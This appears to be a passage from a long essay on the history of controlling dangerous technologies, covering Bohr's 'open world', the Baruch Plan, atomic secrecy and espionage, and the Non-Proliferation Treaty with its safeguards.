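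Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence might use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough. If Caplan is right, restrictions on such technologies are less dangerous than their critics fear but also do less good.

A tyranny can last a long time without covering the world. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments, which control less of their subjects' lives than totalitarian ones do, have been quite durable. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reports that the share of countries without democracy fell sharply after the Soviet collapse and then stabilised, while those countries' share of world output has grown.

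Caplan accepts that if humanity is really doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He doubts that people are good at recognising such emergencies, because few past problems were as intolerable as they seemed. He also doubts that a totalitarian government would be good at preventing disasters. Its officials are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them his priority.

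Most restrictions on dangerous capabilities fall far short of world government. If one country bans private machine guns, its citizens can still see how other countries manage, and perhaps move there. Caplan's argument is much stronger against a rule that every country must obey, especially if a single government or world body enforces it.

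## The case for international control and openness

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up eventually and let an international body run the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The people behind the proposal thought that no government could keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a world of many nuclear-armed governments would probably end in disaster. So they wanted *international control*, which means placing a dangerous technology under a body with authority over states.

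The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the wartime atomic bomb project, thought international control could work only in an "open world", where governments stopped hiding their laboratories, factories and military preparations from one another.

### Bohr's argument

In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Bohr made public the advice he had been giving governments in private, and quoted at length from memoranda he wrote in 1944, 1945 and 1948.

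Niels Bohr started from the premise that the American lead would not last. In July 1944 he told President Roosevelt that the bomb project, though huge, had turned out far smaller than anyone might have expected, and that the work kept revealing easier ways to make bomb material. By March 1945 he thought any country with a large industry might be able to do the same in the near future. A temporary advantage could then leave behind "a perpetual menace to human security".

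Secrecy would make the danger worse. Bohr recalled that fear of being left behind had already driven several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. A government that can't see into a rival's factories has to guess, and a wrong guess could be fatal, so it starts its own programme, which frightens the rival in turn. Hobbes's answer to this kind of distrust was a ruler whom both sides feared, while Bohr wanted each side to be able to see what the other was doing.

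He made the drastic proposal that scientific discoveries be available to everyone and that every major technical enterprise, "industrial as well as military", be open to international control. He didn't expect any government to agree without a guarantee of common security and a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He thought inspectors could do their job because making bomb material takes unusual and conspicuous work.

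His boldest claim was that openness would also make governments less hostile. He expected them to drop many of their suspicions if they knew how people in other countries lived and what they were building. That seems right when the suspicions are false, but when a government is weaker than its rival and has good reason to fear it, opening the country mostly shows the rival where to attack.

Bohr also wanted the Allies to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, since a later offer might look like "an attempt at coercion". After the United Nations talks stalled, he changed the order of his proposal. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, to offer full mutual openness first and settle atomic control afterwards. He thought even a Soviet refusal would do some good, because it would amount to admitting that the Soviet government feared what outsiders would see,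 but Marshall never made the offer.

### Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. Early in 1944, Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, described Bohr's ideas to the president and told Bohr that Roosevelt was interested. Bohr took this news to London.

Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944. Aaserud calls the interview a disaster in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. The president of the Royal Society had worried that Churchill would not understand Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill was preparing for the Normandy landings and spent much of the meeting talking to his science adviser about other things.

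Roosevelt was much warmer when he received Bohr on 26 August, but this may not have meant much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of atomic diplomacy between 1944 and 1951, that Roosevelt had a reputation for never disagreeing with people to their faces. On 19 September he and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They refused to tell the world about the bomb, insisted on the greatest secrecy, and agreed that they might use it against Japan after careful deliberation. They also wanted Bohr watched in case he leaked information, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to his adviser that Bohr should perhaps be locked up, since he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

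Their suspicion came mainly from a letter in which the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza invited Bohr to Moscow, although Bohr had written his refusal with the British secret service.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected something Bohr never proposed. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin about the future. Any public announcement would wait until the American and Soviet governments had reached an understanding. The approach would have given away very little, because Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. He would mainly have learned that his allies were willing to tell him. Instead, at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman casually mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin but proposed no way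 to control it.

### An owner instead of an inspector

After Hiroshima, the American, British and Canadian governments called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945, and the General Assembly set up the commission a month later. The United States then needed a plan to propose to the commission, and a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power and dam-building agency, led them, and Oppenheimer was their main scientist. They worked almost full time for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presents their plan and is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

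Acheson's committee doubted that an agency with "merely police-like powers" could enforce a ban on atomic weapons if countries ran their own atomic programmes and had only promised not to build bombs. The technical reason, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, is that the early steps in making atomic material are the same whether the owner wants electricity or bombs. An inspector at a lawful national plant would therefore have to prove what its owners intended, or notice that a small amount of material was missing. If no country were allowed to own such a plant, an inspector would only have to find one to show a violation.

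The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, and run every plant that made bomb material. It would also do research on explosives, because a body that only policed others would fall behind and fail to recognise a new route to a bomb. Countries could keep their power stations and ordinary research under licence. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope so that it wouldn't work in a weapon.

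Two of the technical assumptions were wrong. Less than two weeks after publication, a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that project scientists had met to consider how much safety denaturing gave. The consultants had admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and Zaidi and Dafoe think denaturing never proved workable. Uranium also proved much more common than expected. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a Los Alamos history, says that owning all the mines was no longer practical by the 1950s. Even if every government had signed in 1946, the authority would probably have needed a new design within a decade.

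The plan would take effect in stages, starting with information and raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It left the United States to decide how long to keep making bombs in the meantime. Bohr disliked the plan because he thought the consultants should have centred it on abolishing secrets.

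### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
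|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns all mines and all dangerous plants | The authority manages dangerous plants; private firms can mine and refine | States keep them |
| Early step | Sharing of information, then transfer of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Last, with no date | Last, with no date | First |
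| Violations | Openness and early warning, with no fixed penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

The report Baruch inherited already had the United States giving up its bombs late. His changes made the bargain harsher for the Soviet Union, which would have to reveal its uranium at the start and could not block punishment later.

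Either order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's order, the United States could look at the Soviet survey, walk out, and still have its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Soviet Union could wait until the Americans had destroyed their bombs and then carry on building its own in secret. Smaller steps would have helped only a little, because the Americans could rebuild a bomb but the Soviet government could never make a known mine secret again. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

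The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered much less. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had praised his proposal to remove the veto so loudly that he found it hard to retreat.

By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which was understood as a veto. The commission admitted in 1948 that it was deadlocked, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

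### Would Stalin have accepted better terms?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think a clearer and better-informed American policy would probably not have changed the outcome.

Most of the historians cited doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. He seems not to have feared an arms race much, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Oppenheimer had worked as hard as anyone for an agreement, yet he wrote in The New York Review of Books that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope".

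A defender of Bohr can reply that nobody tried what he recommended in 1944. Nearly all of this evidence dates from after Hiroshima, and he had predicted that an offer made that late would look like a threat. That is a fair point, but his proposal would probably have failed in 1944 too, because Stalin's government was hostile to openness long before the bomb existed. In 1934 it stopped Kapitza from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge after a summer visit home.

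Washington probably wouldn't have accepted terms that suited Stalin, either. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Baruch's team thought their plan was the most the country could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to further concessions. So the terms deserve some of the blame, but they were harsh because American officials were reluctant to give up the monopoly, and better drafting wouldn't have changed that.

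Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know far less about the Soviet side than the American one. They suggest that history might have gone differently if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945, the two countries had been equally strong militarily, or leaders had worried much more about the distant future.

### What secrecy did to the debate

Bohr's claim that secrecy does harm has better support than his hopes for Stalin. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually said after the war that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. His confidence rested partly on an American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. The effort was secret, so few people could check whether it was working. The scientists Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard all expected a faster Soviet bomb, but security rules kept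 them from arguing the point properly inside the government.

Military planners also knew too little about the American stockpile. In January 1946 a group of them planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that assumed the use of 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

These mistakes probably made an agreement harder to reach. An official who expects a monopoly to last twenty years has less reason to trade it away than one who expects it to last four. Secrecy also delayed serious work on international control until after Hiroshima. The public then heard about Soviet spies in February 1946 and became much less keen on cooperation.

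Zaidi and Dafoe accept that some diplomacy can benefit from secrecy. They cite President Nixon's approach to China, where secrecy let him make an offer that voters might have punished. Bohr objected to secret weapons programmes, but he wanted quiet talks with Stalin before any announcement.

### Would the international owner have too much power?

The Atomic Development Authority would itself have been a concentration of power. Owning all the uranium and every dangerous plant would have given it a more complete monopoly than the United States ever had.

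The consultants saw part of this problem. They left safe activities to individual countries and wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world in a "strategic balance", so that no country would end up with all of them if the authority collapsed. But any host government could then seize the plants on its territory and begin a bomb programme with most of the hard work already done. Putting all the plants in one place would remove that temptation but make it much easier for one country to take over the authority. The authority would therefore face the same choice between spread and concentration that it was meant to avoid.

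Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". His concern was reasonable, since ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The veto would have protected the Soviet Union from a hostile majority, but it would also have shielded Soviet violations from punishment.

Enforcement was another difficulty. The consultants never settled whether the United Nations would destroy the existing bombs or keep them, and some people wanted it to use them for policing. A world body with the only atomic bombs would be much closer to the government Caplan feared, but one without bombs would depend on its strongest members to enforce the rules. Some Americans were ready to enforce them before the Soviet Union had even joined. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George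 Eliot proposed that Washington demand acceptance of the Baruch Plan and bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow refused.

The authority would have been far weaker than a world government because it would have had no army and no control over ordinary citizens. Its eventual successor, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is weaker still. It inspects plants that others own, so it seems very unlikely to oppress anyone.

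### Soviet openness under Gorbachev

Something like Bohr's openness arrived four decades later under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. In July 1986, American scientists working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. An American environmental group had arranged this without waiting for the US government. Bohr had suggested in 1944 that scientists might make this kind of first, non-committal contact.

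The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases and each station people outside one of the other's missile factories. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. In July 1989, Soviet officers even allowed American scientists to measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea.

This gives Bohr's argument some support, because inspections and large cuts went together while the Soviet Union still existed, and neither country had to hand its weapons to a world body. But it's hard to tell whether openness produced the trust. Gorbachev already wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. Each side had thousands of warheads, many of which would survive an attack, so letting inspectors in was much less risky than it would have been for Stalin in 1946. Summerscales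 also credits satellites, earthquake detectors and air sampling, which let each side watch the other without its permission.

American officials also had limits on how much inspection they would accept. They had demanded the right to inspect almost any site at short notice, but dropped the demand in 1987 once it seemed that Moscow might accept it, partly because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants. The Soviet government was open about some things but kept a large biological weapons programme secret throughout these years.

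## Did secrecy keep the atomic bomb from spreading?

Bohr told Roosevelt that the American lead wouldn't last. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945. Secrecy probably explains only a small part of that gap, because Soviet spies had delivered a detailed description of the American bomb by the autumn of 1945. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years finding uranium and building the plants that turn it into bomb material.

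### Secrecy during the war

General Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, on the principle that people should know only what their own jobs required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Scientists disliked these restrictions. Oppenheimer, whose staff designed the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, insisted on weekly meetings so that they could solve problems together. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules didn't allow him to talk to himself.

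*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the government handled the press. The Office of Censorship published long lists of topics for newspapers to avoid, but it couldn't fine anyone who ignored them. In March 1944 a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, back from a holiday in New Mexico, wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos. He named Oppenheimer as its head and repeated rumours of huge explosions. Groves blocked further coverage and considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, but he was in his sixties.

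Manhattan Project security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In 1943 they traced several alarming sermons about uranium to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project stayed hidden from the public surprisingly well, given that about half a million people worked on it at some point.

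Groves also wanted to hide the project from Congress, which might have cut off the money or held hostile inquiries after the war. By the end of the war he had spent about $2.2 billion, including hundreds of millions on untried processes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A few congressional leaders knew what the money was for, and the rest voted for it without knowing. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed not to look into the plants. He got a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, about three years after Soviet intelligence learned of the project.

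Secrecy worked better against Germany, though luck helped. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes how Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his work on using graphite in a nuclear reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and never found their mistake. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. Soviet scientists also noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from the journals, and guessed from this that the Americans were working on a bomb.

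### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946 and gave the Soviet Union detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, volunteered as a spy at nineteen and described the same bomb. Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts, which helped convince them that neither was an American trick. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of some parts. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

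In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb. Ord thinks the summary may have arrived there slightly before American scientists learned what was in the study, because the official who received Washington's copy had filed it away without showing it to them.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, estimates that it saved a year or two, and Ord also gives this as the common estimate. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked whatever the spies sent, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty.

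Gordin's doubt seems too strong. Checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and the spies did more than supply designs. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had thought reactors needed enriched uranium, which they had no means of making. They learned from the report which plants to build, and the historian Richard Rhodes bases his estimate of two years mainly on this.

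Hall was a communist, but he also told his Soviet contact that without the bomb the Soviet Union would be open to blackmail at a peace conference. Half a century later he suggested that breaking the American monopoly might have prevented an atomic attack on China. Nobody can test that claim, but concentrating power in a monopoly gives people who fear it a reason to leak its secrets, and fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were enough to do so.

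### The Franck and Smyth reports

Some Manhattan Project scientists expected secrecy to fail. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a report on what would follow the first use of the bomb. They argued that neither hiding the science nor buying up the raw materials could prevent an arms race, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and perhaps eight or ten to draw level. Because they feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

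The Franck Report predicted the timing of the first foreign bomb almost exactly, but it was written without knowledge of the Soviet spies. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have needed six or seven years if it had not had spies. The report was secret, so the public could not read its case against relying on secrecy until 1946.

Groves then published a great deal. Within a week of Hiroshima the government released an official account by Henry Smyth, which covered reactors and the ways of separating uranium but left out key details of the bomb itself. Groves knew that thousands of people would soon leave the project and talk. A published account would show them exactly what they could say, and he could have them prosecuted for saying more.

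Ord thinks the Smyth Report was of little use to the Soviet Union, which already knew much of what it contained. Gordin thinks it mattered a good deal as a textbook for the thousands of Soviet engineers who joined the programme after the war. Both could be right, since few of those engineers would have seen the spies' papers. Soviet readers even learned from the report's censorship. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about a reactor problem, which was removed from the second. Somebody in the Soviet Union compared the editions line by line and realised that the problem must be important.

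### The Atomic Energy Act and Britain

Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act defined *Restricted Data* as all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official has to decide to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Violators who meant to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. The government used the Act in 1979 to try to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government classified privately produced information as recently as 2001.

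The Act also stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain. British research had helped to start the American programme, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to work together, and their 1944 Hyde Park memorandum promised that this would continue after the war. The Act broke that promise, but the senators who drafted it didn't know about the agreements, which were also secret.

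In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few of his ministers decided to build a British bomb, without telling most of the cabinet. Britain tested it in October 1952. Britain might well have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had removed the main alternative, relying on a shared project. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which restored the partnership Britain had lost.

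### The forecasts and the test

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor repeatedly revised their forecast date for the first Soviet bomb, and most of the revisions made it less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) gives the forecasts up to August 1949, and Burr gives the last one.

| Date of forecast | When it expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
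| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the August forecast and three weeks before the September one. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust, but the September forecast was written without contact with the scientists studying the dust. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

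The analysts were wrong mostly because they were overconfident about uranium. Like Groves, they counted on Western purchases of high-grade ore, and they trusted old geological surveys that showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. In January 1947 an informant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that a chemical plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a material used in refining uranium. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. Analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for that, and kept their forecast. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

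### Know-how and materials

Secrecy can delay a country that doesn't know how to build a bomb, but it does little to delay one that knows how and lacks the uranium or plutonium. The Manhattan Project's spending suggests that getting the material is the larger obstacle. By Ord's breakdown, about 80% of the money went to the two sites that made bomb material, while Los Alamos cost 4% and other research another 4%. These shares understate the difficulty of the science, which depended on a small number of exceptional people. Even so, a country that stole every document from Los Alamos would still have had most of the work to do.

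Both obstacles mattered to the Soviet Union, and the spies helped with each. The country had only poor uranium ore, which would have made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build but was adequate for making plutonium. The spies' information about plutonium therefore weakened the Western effort to corner the uranium market. Captured German uranium also brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

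In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection secret bomb designs still gave. Its Nth Country Experiment asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified publications. They could communicate with the committee watching them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions (National Security Archive, 2025). They finished in 1967. One of them, David Dobson, later recalled a Livermore weapons designer, James Frank, telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the same size as the Hiroshima explosion.

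The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that two Livermore reviewers wrote that the physicists had too much confidence in their predicted explosion. The government has blacked out so much of the record that outsiders can't tell who was right. The physicists were also unusually able and could use Livermore's computers. Even if their design was good, it existed only on paper. To build it, a government would need plutonium plants, which the physicists estimated would cost about $60 million, and engineers with practical skills that are hard to learn from documents. Frank himself thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

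The experiment suggests that by the 1960s the secrecy of bomb designs was a modest obstacle for a competent government, though it may still have been a serious one for a small terrorist group.

### What secrecy cost at home

Secrecy let a few people make decisions that affected everyone. Roosevelt gave atomic policy to a committee of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the project's scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. According to Ord, the petition never reached him. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The public heard about that dispute mainly because a senator let it slip on television. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months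 later.

Security officials also drove away people the country needed, and in one case this helped another country acquire American technology that officials meant to protect. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after closed hearings in which his doubts about the hydrogen bomb counted against him. The US government annulled that decision in 2022. Officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer working in California, of disloyalty without proving it. They deported him in 1955, and he went on to build missiles for China.

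It's harder to tell how much secrecy slowed American science. The 1946 Act kept private companies from owning reactors until Congress loosened it in 1954, which probably delayed civilian nuclear power. But the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, before any other country, so secrecy can't have slowed weapons work severely.

### Was a few years' delay worth it?

A defender of secrecy can concede most of these drawbacks and still argue that even a short delay was valuable. The value of the delay depends partly on what the United States did while it had the only bombs. It offered the Baruch Plan and relied on the bomb to protect Western Europe. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, it moved bombers to Britain as a warning, although those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs.

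The United States didn't use its monopoly to try to rule the world, which Orwell had feared a holder of the bomb might do. But the monopoly didn't stop communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in 1948, when the United States had only about fifty bombs. Its restraint may therefore be weak evidence of what a much stronger sole holder would do. The only atomic attacks also took place when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. The attack on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

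The Korean War is the best argument that a longer delay would have mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948, partly because he feared the United States would intervene, but agreed to one in 1950. Burr thinks the Soviet bomb emboldened him. If spying brought that bomb forward by two or three years, better security might have postponed or even prevented a war that killed more than two million people. But by 1950 communists had also won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea, so Stalin might have agreed without a bomb.

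## Does the nuclear two-tier order hold, and what does it cost?

Secrecy did little to stop a determined government from getting uranium or plutonium. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which focused on restricting those materials and divided its members into two tiers.

### The treaty, article by article

Six provisions of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* make up most of the bargain. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the full text.

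| Article | Who has the duty or right | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a country without them to make them |
| II | All other members | They may not make nuclear weapons, acquire them in any other way, or seek help in making them |
| III | All other members; for exports, everyone | They accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material; no member may export such material or special equipment to them without inspection |
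| IV | Everyone | All keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those who can should help the rest |
| VI | Everyone | All must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |
| IX(3) | The five | A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |

China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it tested a bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. India tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of them can block a change to the cutoff date.

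The duties also differ in precision. A member without nuclear weapons must open talks on its inspection agreement by a fixed date, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months, while Article VI sets no deadline.

Many governments noticed the imbalance. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors enforce Article III. France also abstained, although the treaty gave it a privileged place. France and China did not join until 1992.

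### How inspectors keep track of uranium and plutonium

The inspections, called safeguards, track nuclear material because people and ideas are much harder to track. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a bomb maker has to extract it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

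Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check those declarations against what they find. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should have 110 left. If the inspectors find 104, someone has to explain the missing 6. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

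Accounting for plutonium gets harder as plants get bigger. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At large plants inspectors therefore rely heavily on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

Under the basic safeguards agreement, inspectors also see only what a government has declared. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the protocol is in force only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

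Article IV also lets member states run their own enrichment plants, a problem the Acheson–Lilienthal report had tried to solve through international ownership. Enriching uranium to 5% takes roughly 70% of the work needed to make bomb-grade material. A member can therefore obey every rule and still be, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine

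In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

That comparison makes the treaty look a little better than it should. Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which forecast eight new nuclear powers by 1973 and many more soon afterwards if bombs became much cheaper. Four of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually built bombs, although South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four were Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden.

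Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Egypt, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, Iraq and Syria all seem to have taken serious steps towards a bomb. Governments hide this work, so historians' lists differ, but on this count ten countries have built nuclear weapons and eleven tried without finishing. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, would have predicted a very different outcome. In 1960 he observed that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it was physically able to.

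### What kept the number down?

Comparing how many members and non-members built bombs can't show whether the treaty worked, because governments choose whether to join. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have never wanted a bomb and 20 want one badly. If the 80 join and the 20 stay out, no member will build a bomb and many non-members will, even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. According to the CSIS essay *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had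 linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant link.

The pairing matches countries only on traits that researchers can measure. Governments that secretly want a bomb have strong reasons to hide it, so some of the sixfold difference may come from unmeasured differences in intent. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their estimate also can't separate the treaty's effect from the effect of the threat of sanctions or bombing against countries that broke their promises.

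American sanctions have a poor reputation because they rarely stop a nuclear weapons programme that has already begun. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions works earlier, by deterring countries from starting one. A government that depends on American aid and expects to lose it never starts a programme, so it is never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that can withstand sanctions, and only they appear in the record of sanctions that failed.

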